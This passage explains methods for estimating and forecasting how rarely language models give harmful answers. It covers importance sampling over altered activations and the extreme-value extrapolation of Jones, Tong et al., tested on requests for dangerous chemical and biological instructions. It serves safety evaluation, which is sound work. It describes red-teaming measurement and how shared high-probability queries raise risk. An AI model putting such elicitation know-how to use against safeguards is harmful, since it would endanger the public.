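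Both ARC's experiment and the follow-up are far from real use. Their inputs are strings of independently chosen tokens, and the "harmful" output is a single token that a filter could easily block. ARC is more worried about long texts and sequences of actions.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a query. The method alters the model's internal activations so that harmful answers become common, samples answers from the altered model, and weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model. If an answer has a probability of one in ten million under the original model and one in 100 under the altered model, its weight is 0.00001. The method also keeps the altered model close to the original, because very uneven weights would make the estimate noisy.

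### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A developer who has tested 1,000 queries without a failure may want to know what will happen after 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. Two queries that were both refused may have elicitation probabilities of 0.1% and one in a billion, so the probabilities are much more informative than the refusals.

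Their forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which was used earlier to extrapolate from near misses on the road. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst query. Suppose p is typically 0.01% for the worst of 100 queries and 0.1% for the worst of 1,000. The factor is then 0.75, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is about 2%.

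The risk from many harmless-looking queries can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.001%, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk separately from the risk of the worst query.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a broader set of tests, which used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, 72% were that close. The average error in those tests was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the queries. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor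 of ten must have missed by an average factor of at least about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the simpler one did so in 72%.

Most of these tests used the token probability of one harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model but misses answers that give the same instructions in different words. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated the harmful instructions. The forecasts remained fairly accurate, and were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. But sampling takes many runs of the model, and 100 answers per query are too few to distinguish an elicitation probability of 0.01% from zero.

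The largest deployment in the tests was only about a thousand times the size of the evaluation, while real models answer billions of queries. The line also depends on only ten test queries. The method assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but those of people who want the harmful answer will not. If one of them publishes a query with a 2% elicitation probability and 200 others each try it once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98%.
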